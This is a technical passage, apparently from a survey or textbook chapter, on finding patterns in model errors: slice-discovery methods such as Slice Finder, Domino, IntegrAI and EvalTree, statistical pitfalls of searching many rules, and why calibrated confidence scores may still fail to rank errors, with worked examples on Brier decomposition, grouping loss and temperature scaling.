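A single tree for all the photographs predicted the verdict correctly 60% of the time, compared with 58% for always predicting "satisfactory". Separate trees for each cluster reached 76% when they were based on the objects and activities that workers had listed. Some of that gain came from the clustering alone. Workers were satisfied with 77% of the captions for trains, and the train tree was right about equally often, so its conditions added nothing. For snowboarding, the tree raised accuracy from 75% to 95%. The clusters averaged only about 33 photographs, so the results for any one cluster are uncertain.

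A program can search through combinations of conditions instead of growing a tree. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes one such program, Slice Finder.

1. Divide numerical features such as age into ranges, and list every rule with one condition.
2. Compare the model's loss inside and outside each rule, and keep the rules with a large enough difference.
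3. Test those rules for statistical significance, starting with the ones that cover most cases, and report the ones that pass.
4. Add a condition to each rule that did not pass, and repeat until there are enough results.

The second step uses the effect size

φ = √2 · (L_in − L_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out),

where L is the average loss inside or outside the rule and σ² is its variance. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output, "old" has an effect size of 0.45 in the hospital example:

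√2 × (0.4 − 0.2) / √(0.24 + 0.16) ≈ 0.45.

The threshold affects how specific Slice Finder's reported patterns are. At 0.4, the search reports "old" and never examines "old and high blood pressure", where every output is wrong. At 0.5, no single condition passes, so the search continues and finds both groups of errors exactly.

A decision tree assigns each case to one branch, whereas Slice Finder can report overlapping rules. Chung and colleagues compared Slice Finder's search with a decision tree and clustering by planting errors in randomly chosen, sometimes overlapping groups. The search recovered these groups more accurately than the decision tree, and clustering did much worse than either.

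### Clusters of similar inputs

Rules and trees need named features, which many datasets lack. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often miss a collapsed lung in a patient without a tube, and the records may not show which patients had a tube.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) looks for such groups in three steps. First, it converts each input to an embedding, a list of numbers, using a model that also embeds text, so that a picture of a dog and the phrase "a dog" get similar embeddings. Second, it clusters inputs with similar embeddings, true labels and predictions. Including the labels and predictions separates, say, dogs that the classifier recognises from similar dogs that it mistakes for cats. Third, it describes each cluster with text whose embedding is close to the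 cluster.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known groups on which a model did badly. The settings covered photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the group exactly in 35% of settings.

The Spotlight, an earlier method, searches for dense regions of the embedding space where the classifier's loss is high. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared the Spotlight with several other methods on four image datasets, each with two known groups of errors. Waterbirds, for example, contains land birds photographed on water and water birds photographed on land. For each known group, they took the best-matching cluster and counted how many of its ten most typical members belonged to the group. The table shows the average shares for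 an ordinary neural network.

| Dataset | Domino | Spotlight | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

K-means groups inputs by similarity without using information about errors, so it can put correctly and incorrectly classified inputs in the same cluster. The Spotlight uses the loss, but Konforti and colleagues suggest that a high loss does not distinguish one kind of error from another.

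Even Domino's figures overstate the quality of its clusters. On Waterbirds, about half of the ten most typical members belonged to the known group, but only 5% of the whole cluster did, so inspecting those ten would give a misleading picture of the rest. Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on the ten-example measure, but it works only on classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size", and then use them to choose a label.

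*GH-ESD* (2025) notes that in tests with known groups, a method may split one group into several or merge several into one, so the share of groups it appears to find depends on what counts as a match. A known group may also describe the errors poorly. For example, the classifiers in Konforti and colleagues' experiments correctly labelled about 80% of one such group, land birds on water.

People can also help find a group's limits. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a program picks examples it is unsure about and a person decides whether each belongs to the group. In tests on toxic language, the accuracy was comparable to training on all the labels.

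### From clusters to sentences

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed IntegrAI, which finds regions in an embedding space and has a language model describe them. A region has a centre c, a radius γ and a list of weights w that determine how much each dimension counts. An input belongs to the region if its embedding e satisfies

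‖w ∘ (e − c)‖ < γ,

where ∘ multiplies the two lists number by number. (In the full version, e also includes the model's output.) With c = (2, 1), w = (1, 0.5) and γ = 1, the point (2.5, 2) differs from the centre by (0.5, 1). The weights reduce this to (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, so the point is inside.

Each region comes with advice to use the model's answer or ignore it. IntegrAI adjusts the region's centre, weights and radius to maximise how much a user would gain by following the advice instead of their old habits. It adds regions one at a time and sets a minimum and maximum size, because small regions are rarely useful and large ones are hard to describe. It can also require the advice to be right for most cases in the region. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' tests, each region had to contain between 1% and 20% of the data, and its advice had to be right for at least 80%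 of its cases.

To describe a region, IntegrAI gives a language model short texts describing 15 random examples from inside the region and five from outside, and prompts it to describe how the two groups differ. It then selects two counterexamples, the outside example most similar to the description and the inside example least similar to it. It adds each to its group, prompts the model for a new description, and repeats the process.

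One region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways, night and weather, but not the lack of traffic, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The search for counterexamples then found a picture of a busy city street at night. After two rounds, the description specified a clear, uncongested highway. Comparison with examples outside the set also made a short description more specific when IntegrAI described pictures containing apples as "apple" instead of "fruit".

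A method can describe a region fluently even when it has drawn the region poorly. Mozannar and colleagues planted regions in three datasets and measured how well IntegrAI recovered them using the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. IntegrAI scored 0.02 on road pictures, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. Domino scored 0.05, 0.04 and 0.11. The descriptions can also be wrong. Konforti and colleagues used Domino to describe a cluster of misclassified pictures of women, and one of the keywords it gave was "man".

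*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes test questions before clustering them, rather than after. A language model first states which skill each question requires. The method then embeds these statements, groups them into clusters, divides the clusters into smaller ones, and has the language model summarise each cluster, producing a tree of skills from general to specific. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini was 75.1% accurate at counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% at analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

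EvalTree reports a skill as a weakness if the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold both for the skill as a whole and for each of its sufficiently large subdivisions. It therefore doesn't report "algebra" if a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic operations. When Zeng and colleagues planted ten weaknesses in simulated results, EvalTree usually recovered them better than two rival methods.

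An apparent weakness may also come from the people who judge the answers. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found that GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a skill described as inclusive and ethical communication. Many of the prompts for this skill were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

### Patterns that arise by chance

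With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,160 rules of one to three conditions, and a search through that many is likely to find some with high error rates by luck. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of error on every case. A rule that covers 20 cases will include two errors on average, but about 1.1% of such rules will include six or more. Among 1,000 such rules, about 11 would have error rates of at least 30%, three times the true rate. On new cases, those 11 rules would have an average error rate of about 10%.

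Large groups are much less likely to mislead in this way. The rule for fractions with different denominators covers 80 cases. About eight of them would be errors by chance, but 40 are, which is far too many to be luck.

Ordinary significance tests are unreliable when many candidate regions are tested, because each test has its own chance of a false alarm. Chung and colleagues calculate that with a 5% chance per test, eight independent tests have a 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Slice Finder therefore sets a limited allowance for false alarms. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and each significant result adds to it. Another standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of candidates grows.

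In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) examined 34 properties of questions and long documents in relation to Claude Haiku 4.5's errors. The most promising was a high density of entity phrases, such as names. The error rate on documents with this property was 36 percentage points lower than on the rest. Tested alone, this result had a p-value of 0.00825, meaning that chance would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time. Correcting for the 34 candidates raised the p-value to 0.28 (34 × 0.00825). On questions they had set aside, the difference shrank to 5 points.

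SliceLine, a fast search through combinations of conditions, found a group of questions in the same benchmark with an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% for all the questions. Yet none of the 41 properties tested in the main analysis passed the checks, so much of the 93% may be a product of the search.

The JANUS procedure shuffles each property's labels among the questions to estimate how large a difference can arise by chance. It keeps the properties with larger differences, then requires a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on fresh questions. The shuffling had no advantage over Benjamini–Hochberg. In simulations based on the long-document questions but with no real patterns, JANUS reported a false pattern in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same check on fresh data.

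Such safeguards also reject real patterns when data are scarce. With 115 to 160 questions per test, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations. It confirmed about 80% only when the difference was at least 36 points. A search that confirms nothing on so few questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's errors have no pattern.

### Can these methods find known failure patterns?

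Stringham and colleagues tested four methods on the errors language models made on MMLU exam questions, grouped by subject, and on 4,900 school mathematics problems from MathCAMPS, grouped by 49 curriculum standards. They counted a subject or standard as a known failure pattern if the model's error ratio on it was at least 0.5, or one wrong answer in three. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one such pattern, which contained 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which contained 37.6%, so most of both models' errors were outside the known patterns.

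In the simplest method, direct prompting, GPT-4o was given all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common. D5 also included correctly answered questions for comparison. The other two methods were IntegrAI and Mapper graphs. The Mapper method built overlapping clusters from embeddings and merged neighbouring clusters that contained errors.

OpenAI's o3-mini rated each description against each known pattern from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). A method's recall is the average, over the known patterns, of the best rating any of its descriptions received. With K known patterns p and descriptions d, this is

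recall = (1/K) Σₖ maxⱼ rating(dⱼ, pₖ).

Stringham and colleagues judged that descriptions rated 4 were usually detailed enough to be useful, while those rated 3 often left out something important. For example, "requires addition of fractions" got a 3 when the known pattern was adding and subtracting fractions with different denominators. Ratings by o3-mini agreed closely with a person's.

| Questions and model | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
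|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| MMLU mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

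Direct prompting often came close to 4. IntegrAI's highest score was 3.25, for Claude 3 Opus, when it also received that model's written reasoning. Including the reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others. When it hurt, the descriptions tended to mention a problem's complexity or number of steps instead of its mathematical content. Having fewer patterns to find did not make the task easier.

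The highest scores came from MMLU, the least demanding test. All five of its mathematics subjects counted as failure patterns, so a method could do well by naming the topics in the data, without distinguishing hard ones from easy ones. On MathCAMPS, only a few of the 49 standards counted, which makes direct prompting's scores of 3.66 to 3.92 for three of the models more impressive. But recall does not fall when a method reports false patterns, so a method that listed all 49 standards would score 5 without showing where the model errs. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to judge the full set of patterns a method produces.

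GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the descriptions for direct prompting, and newer models may do better. Still, IntegrAI's modest scores suggest that its descriptions may have been too imprecise, which could be one reason why Mozannar and colleagues' attempt to teach users its patterns did not improve their accuracy on MMLU questions.

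## Does calibrated confidence show where a model errs?

Descriptions of failure patterns leave out many errors, so users may also want a confidence score for each output. Developers usually check such scores for calibration. A score is calibrated if 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct, 95% of those with a score of 0.95, and so on:

P(output is correct | score = s) = s.

This is a condition on groups of outputs that share a score. A score can meet it without separating right outputs from wrong ones.

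### Three calibrated reporters

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and three reporters each score its outputs.

| Reporter | Scores | Right outputs at each score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.8 on all 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Two-level | 0.95 on 60, 0.575 on 40 | 57 of 60, 23 of 40 | 0.78 |
| Perfect | 1 on 80, 0 on 20 | 80 of 80, 0 of 20 | 1.00 |

All three reporters are perfectly calibrated, but their scores reveal very different amounts about the error boundary. The constant reporter always gives the model's accuracy as its score, so a user has no reason to check one output rather than another. The perfect reporter's scores give the error boundary exactly. The two-level reporter gives the lower score to 17 of the 20 errors, but also to 23 correct outputs.

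Training can improve a model's calibration a lot but only slightly improve how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Jenane and colleagues found this on school mathematics problems when they trained a language model to state its uncertainty.

Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so researchers usually sort them into ranges, called bins. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

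ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − average score in bin b|.

It is zero for all three reporters, so it can't tell them apart.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score does distinguish them. If mᵢ is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and sᵢ is its score, then

B = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − mᵢ)².

Lower is better. The constant reporter gets 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, the two-level reporter 0.126 and the perfect reporter 0. (Some papers add up the squared gaps for "correct" and "incorrect" separately, which doubles these figures.)

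The Brier score combines two kinds of failing. Let w_s be the share of outputs with score s, and c_s the share of those outputs that are correct. Then

B = Σ w_s (s − c_s)² + Σ w_s c_s (1 − c_s).

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, called refinement, depends only on how the reporter groups the outputs, and is small when the outputs in each group are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect. For the three calibrated reporters the first sum is zero, so their Brier scores equal their refinement.

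Now add an overconfident reporter, who uses the same two groups as the two-level reporter but scores them 0.99 and 0.9. The miscalibration term is

0.6 × (0.99 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.575)² ≈ 0.043,

and the Brier score is 0.169. That is worse than the constant reporter's 0.16, even though the overconfident reporter's AUROC is 0.78 and the constant reporter's is 0.50. Changing the two scores to 0.95 and 0.575 removes the miscalibration. It leaves the other 0.126 as it was, because the groups are the same.

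### When to accept an output

To see what these differences are worth, suppose that accepting a right output gains g, accepting a wrong one costs l, and rejecting an output earns nothing. If an output is right with probability p, accepting it pays on average when

p·g − (1 − p)·l ≥ 0, or p ≥ l / (g + l).

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. Rabanser and Papernot cite his 1957 paper on character recognition as an origin of classifiers that can decline to answer. In CAJA, the game in which players accept or override an adviser, a right answer earns 4 cents and a wrong one costs 16, so the threshold is 16/20 = 0.8, where accepting and rejecting are worth the same on average.

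| Reporter | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Earnings per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 80 | 20 | $0 |
| Overconfident | 100 | 80 | 20 | $0 |
| Two-level | 60 | 57 | 3 | $1.80 |
| Perfect | 80 | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |

Both of the overconfident reporter's scores are above 0.8, so a user who trusts them accepts every output. Recalibrating the scores raises the earnings to $1.80. A user with a record of past outputs could earn the same without recalibrating, by accepting only the outputs scored 0.99. Calibration saves the user from having to find a new threshold whenever the stakes change. But earning the remaining $1.40 requires telling apart outputs that have the same score, which calibration can't do.

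A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without showing which of its predictions are wrong. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compare two imaginary models that predict share prices. The first is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but gives 0.6 to every right prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. The first model has the better expected calibration error (0 against 0.40), and the second has the better AUROC (1 against 0.5). They point out that an investor could use the second model to make only correct decisions.

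With CAJA's payoffs, however, the first model earns $3.00 per 100 cases and the second at most $1.60, because it is rarely right. The second would earn more than the first only if a wrong acceptance cost over 44 cents. An investor who applied Chow's rule to the second model's raw scores would earn nothing, since both scores are below 0.8. The scores mark the error boundary exactly, but the investor needs past results to learn that the model is right when its score is 0.6 and wrong when it is 0.4.

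### Inputs that share a score

A calibrated score can be wrong for every individual it covers. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that gives everyone in a group a 0.6 risk of cancer. If 60% of the group have cancer, the score is calibrated, even though everyone in one half might have it and only 20% of the other half. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found passages in well-regarded works that confuse calibrated scores with true individual probabilities.

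The error that remains when a calibrated score lumps such inputs together is called grouping loss. Let η be the correctness probability of a particular input, and c the share of right outputs among all inputs with the same score. Refinement then splits into two parts:

refinement = E[(η − c)²] + E[η(1 − η)],

where E denotes the average over all cases. The first part is the grouping loss. The second is irreducible for anyone who has only the input to go on.

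Suppose that every case to which the two-level reporter gives 0.95 really has a correctness probability of 0.95, and that the 40 cases scored 0.575 consist of 20 with a correctness probability of 0.95 and 20 with 0.2. These 40 average 0.575, so the score is calibrated. The grouping loss is 0.4 × 0.375² ≈ 0.056, and the other 0.070 of the Brier score is irreducible. A user who could separate the two groups of 20 would accept 80 outputs, 76 of them right, and earn $2.40 instead of $1.80. Nobody could reliably earn the full $3.20, because even the complete input leaves some doubt about each output.

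The hospital model uses only age. A user who also sees only the patients' ages can give calibrated scores of 0.8 for young patients and 0.6 for old ones. These scores have a Brier score of 0.2, all of which is grouping loss, because knowing blood pressure as well would show whether the model is correct for each patient.

Scores and outcomes alone can't show how much of the refinement term is grouping loss. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that puts the chance of heads at 50%. It may have identified a fair coin, or it may be unable to distinguish two coins with opposite biases. Over many such coins, half the tosses come up heads either way.

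### Do real networks have grouping loss?

Grouping loss is hard to measure because a test shows only whether the classifier got each input right or wrong, not its probability of being correct on that input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore compare regions instead of single inputs.

1. Sort the outputs into bins with similar scores.
2. Within each bin, use half of the cases to grow a decision tree that divides the inputs into regions where the classifier does better or worse.
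3. Measure the accuracy in each region on the other half.
4. Calculate how much the regions' accuracies vary around the average for the bin.

This method resembles the search for failure patterns with decision trees, but it searches separately among outputs with similar scores. If a bin with a score of 0.7 splits into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the variance between regions is 0.1² = 0.01. This is a lower bound on the true grouping loss, because accuracy may also vary within each region.

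The raw estimate needs two corrections. First, observed accuracy differs between regions partly by chance. Two regions of 30 cases, each with a true accuracy of 0.7, would show an average variance of 0.0035 between them even though their true accuracies are equal. Second, binning inflates the estimate, because a bin that covers scores from 0.7 to 0.8 groups together outputs that the original score distinguished. In a simulation where Perez-Lebel and colleagues knew the true grouping loss, the uncorrected estimate was far too high, while the corrected one was close to the true value but below it.

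They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the same classes in forms such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. Recalibration did not remove it. After recalibration, the scores of one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, matched its average accuracy but were much too high for one region of inputs and much too low for another. Judging by the pictures, the regions often differed in how realistic the images were or in the style of depiction.

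Perez-Lebel and colleagues found similar results for text. They trained BART, a language model from 2019, to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic. They found grouping loss on five topics absent from this training, but no evidence of it on the five topics the training had covered.

On familiar inputs, calibrated scores may be close to individual correctness probabilities. A lower bound near zero can't establish this, because the tree searched the activations of each network's second-to-last layer and could miss differences that the network does not represent there. The evidence is much stronger on unfamiliar inputs, where a positive lower bound means that the loss is real. A user who knows that a picture is a tattoo rather than a photograph could therefore improve on a calibrated score.

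Johnson and colleagues propose a remedy that requires two independent answers for each training input, such as labels from two people. They train a model to predict both answers, and let it see the first before it predicts the second. If the model already knows the true probabilities, seeing the first answer doesn't help. Take two coins that come up heads 90% and 10% of the time, and a model that can't tell which one it has. At first it gives heads a probability of 0.5. After seeing one toss land heads, it should raise this to

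0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Multiplying the initial probability by the increase gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This equals the variance of the two coins' probabilities, since each is 0.4 away from 0.5 and 0.4² = 0.16. For a fair coin, the increase and the variance would both be zero. The result depends on the model being calibrated on pairs, which many tasks don't supply. Two doctors can label the same X-ray independently, but a hospital can't discharge the same patient twice and see whether they return each time.

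### Distance from the best possible ordering

Grouping loss matters to a user because it leads to accepting the wrong outputs. Rabanser and Papernot measure this effect directly. They start from an oracle that accepts every right output before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy is a and the user accepts a share c of outputs, the oracle's accuracy on the accepted outputs is

1 for c ≤ a, and a/c for c > a.

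The selective-classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the real score's accuracy at the same acceptance rate. The table shows these accuracies for the calibrated reporters, with ties broken at random.

| Acceptance rate | Oracle | Constant | Two-level | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
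| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At an acceptance rate of 80%, the constant reporter's gap is 0.20 and the two-level reporter's is 0.14, although neither has any calibration error.

Part of such a gap may be unavoidable, because the oracle knows how every case turns out. The best that anyone can do with the input alone is to accept outputs in order of their correctness probability η. Let A* be the outputs accepted in this way, and A the same number of outputs accepted by the real score. The ranking term is

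E[η | A*] − E[η | A],

the accuracy lost by accepting outputs in the wrong order. The whole gap is this term plus the distance between the oracle and the best ordering by η.

In the version of the example with two hidden kinds of case, 80 outputs each have a 0.95 probability of being correct, so the best ordering reaches an accuracy of 0.95 at an acceptance rate of 80%. The two-level reporter reaches 0.856. Of its 0.144 gap, 0.050 is unavoidable with any score and 0.094 is ranking error. About two-thirds of the gap therefore comes from the order of the scores, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated.

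Rabanser and Papernot name five sources of the gap: ranking error, noise in the true labels, approximation error, chance variation in a finite test, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and changes in the kind of input. Approximation error is how far the model falls short of the best possible classifier on the accepted cases. The sources overlap in practice, since a more capable model often also ranks its outputs better.

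Their experiments changed one source at a time. The accuracy curves came closer to the oracle's with more capable image classifiers. They fell further below the oracle's with noisier labels, with more heavily corrupted test images, and when a model that detects cancer in tissue images received images from a different hospital system.

A smaller gap does not always mean a better ordering, though. Rabanser and Papernot also tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They summarised the gap as an area, averaging it over all acceptance rates. A score that orders outputs at random has an accuracy of a at every acceptance rate, so its area is

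a + a ln(1/a) − a = −a ln a.

The last two columns apply this formula to their results.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Gap area | Area for a random order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| 4 billion parameters, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

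The larger model has a smaller gap on both tests. But relative to a random order, it does no better than the smaller model, so its higher accuracy is enough to explain the smaller gap. Galil and colleagues also warn that this area is sensitive to a model's accuracy.

On the noisiest quarter of the MMLU questions, the smaller model's area was 0.316. Ordering the answers at random gives an area of at most 0.368, whatever the model's accuracy, so the model's confidence was little or no help in ordering these answers.

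### Can calibration improve the ordering?

Rabanser and Papernot compared ways of scoring the outputs of three image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 100 labels. Temperature scaling, the most common method of recalibration, consistently reduced the calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. They found the same pattern with the smaller Gemma model and an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of it.

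Many kinds of recalibration apply a strictly increasing function to each score, which leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. At any acceptance rate, a user therefore accepts the same outputs as before, so AUROC and the gap stay the same.

Isotonic regression and histogram binning, two other common methods, can do harm by merging different scores. If 0.91 and 0.94 both become 0.92, a user can no longer use the scores to choose between the two outputs. Histogram binning can also reverse the order of two outputs, because it replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin, and a higher bin may be less accurate than a lower one. Isotonic regression never reverses the order.

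Temperature scaling can change the order, for a less obvious reason. A classifier computes a number z_j for each label j, and turns these numbers into probabilities with

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

The temperature T is 1 by default. Raising T makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it makes the leading label stand out more. The confidence score is the largest p_j. With two labels, this score depends only on the difference between the two numbers, and changing T doesn't affect how outputs rank by confidence. With three or more labels, changing T can change this ranking, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot shows.

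| Input | Numbers for the three labels | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Changing the temperature can change which of two inputs looks more doubtful. Suppose the leading label has two moderately strong alternatives on the first input, and one very strong and one weak alternative on the second. At a low temperature, the strongest alternative matters most, so the second input looks more doubtful. Raising the temperature enough gives every alternative more weight and makes the first input look more doubtful instead.

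Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps affect only a vanishingly small share of inputs, because two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't follow. In the example, the scores are equal only at a temperature of about 1.7, but their order is reversed at every higher temperature. Experiments are needed to find out how often swaps occur and whether they help.

Two large sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether calibration helps detect errors. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) concluded that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for this purpose. Galil and colleagues examined 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC.

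This is partly because the studies mostly tested different things. Zhu and colleagues concentrated on training methods that produce better-calibrated networks. For example, mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. The table shows some of their results for one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

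| Training method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 0.908 |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 0.869 |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 0.907 |
| Flat minima | 0.50% | 0.938 |

Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the right label, did the most harm, with an AUROC of 0.819. Zhu and colleagues found that it lowered the network's confidence in many correct outputs, so their scores overlapped more with those of errors. This brought the average confidence closer to the accuracy, but the scores contained less information about which images were hard. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, a 2024 follow-up, extends the finding to methods for detecting unfamiliar kinds of input.

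The last row of the table shows their own remedy, which looks for flat minima, settings of the network's weights at which small changes barely increase the loss. It improved both calibration and ranking, so the two goals don't conflict. A score can achieve both completely, as the perfect reporter shows.

The two studies differ on temperature scaling. Zhu and colleagues found that it made ranking slightly worse when they chose the temperature on separate validation data, and helped only negligibly even when they chose it on the test data. But Galil and colleagues also found that models tended to gain in AUROC when the method chose a temperature below 1 and to lose when it chose one above 1. Correcting overconfidence generally takes a temperature above 1, and Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as generally overconfident. Their results may therefore agree with Galil and colleagues'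 results for the same kind of model, although neither study tested this explanation.

Calibration error is also an unreliable guide to which models rank their outputs best. Across all 523 classifiers, those with lower calibration error tended to have a higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of −0.44. The relationship was stronger among 33 ResNet models (−0.74), but it was reversed among 28 XCiT models (0.76), where those with a higher AUROC tended to be worse calibrated.

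Neither measure shows how much better a score could be. As a practical test, Rabanser and Papernot suggest training an assessor on the network's internal features and checking whether it predicts errors better than the network's own confidence. They tracked the assessor's advantage, measured as the difference between the two Brier scores, during training. On CIFAR-10 the advantage hardly changed. On CIFAR-100 it grew considerably for ordinary networks, with or without temperature scaling, and on a set of car photographs it grew even more. Ensembles were the only models for which the advantage was small on all three datasets. An advantage in Brier score can come from better calibration as well as better ranking. But it also appeared after temperature scaling, which suggests that the networks' features contained information about their errors that their confidence scores did not reflect.

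## What limits how completely errors can be located?

Anyone who can locate all the errors of a two-label classifier can remove them by reversing the incorrect outputs. The same argument applies to any group of errors that someone can describe, which limits what is left to find in a well-trained model.

### Reversing the outputs in a region

Suppose a model errs on 100 of 1,000 patients, and a rule picks out 50 patients, of whom the model gets 35 wrong. Reversing the output for all 50 corrects 35 errors and creates 15 new ones, so the total falls from 100 to 80. If the model got only 20 of the 50 wrong, reversing would raise the total to 110. In general, if a rule covers a share q of inputs and the model errs on a share e of those, reversing changes the overall error rate by

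q(1 − 2e).

If a developer can describe a region where a binary classifier is wrong more than half the time, reversing its outputs there gives a better model. Once the developer has done this for every such region, the model errs on at most half of the inputs in any region the developer can describe. The remaining errors look random to the developer, and a warning about any of these regions will cover at least as many right outputs as wrong ones.

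The hospital model that uses only age has a sharp error boundary, but only someone who also sees blood pressure can locate it. So a sharp error boundary in a two-label model is a sign that whoever found it has information that the training either did not use or used badly.

*CheXbreak* (2021) tried this kind of repair on models that detect diseases in chest X-rays. The researchers trained assessors to predict the models' errors, then reversed the outputs most likely to be wrong. Assessors with a high AUROC did not always improve the diagnoses. For example, if a model errs on 5% of X-rays, an assessor that finds a group with 40% errors performs well, but reversing the outputs in that group would introduce more errors than it fixed.

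With more than two labels, errors can be easy to locate but impossible to correct, because knowing that an output is wrong does not identify the right label. Suppose a model with ten labels outputs "dog" for 100 photographs and is right about 30. If 45 of the others show wolves, changing the output to "wolf" for all 100 raises the number of correct outputs from 30 to 45. If the other 70 are instead spread evenly over the nine remaining labels, each of those labels fits about eight photographs, and "dog" is still the best answer despite an error rate of 70%. With k labels, the most common true label in such a group fits at least 1/k of the cases, so changing every output to that label leaves an error rate of at most 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten.

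*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a competition based on this argument. Participants submit a group of inputs and a replacement model that does better on that group. If the improvement holds up on fresh data, the system uses the replacement for that group from then on. A model is as good as the available features allow exactly when no such pair of group and replacement exists. Requiring a replacement separates errors that someone can fix from cases that are hard for everyone, such as pictures of partly hidden faces.

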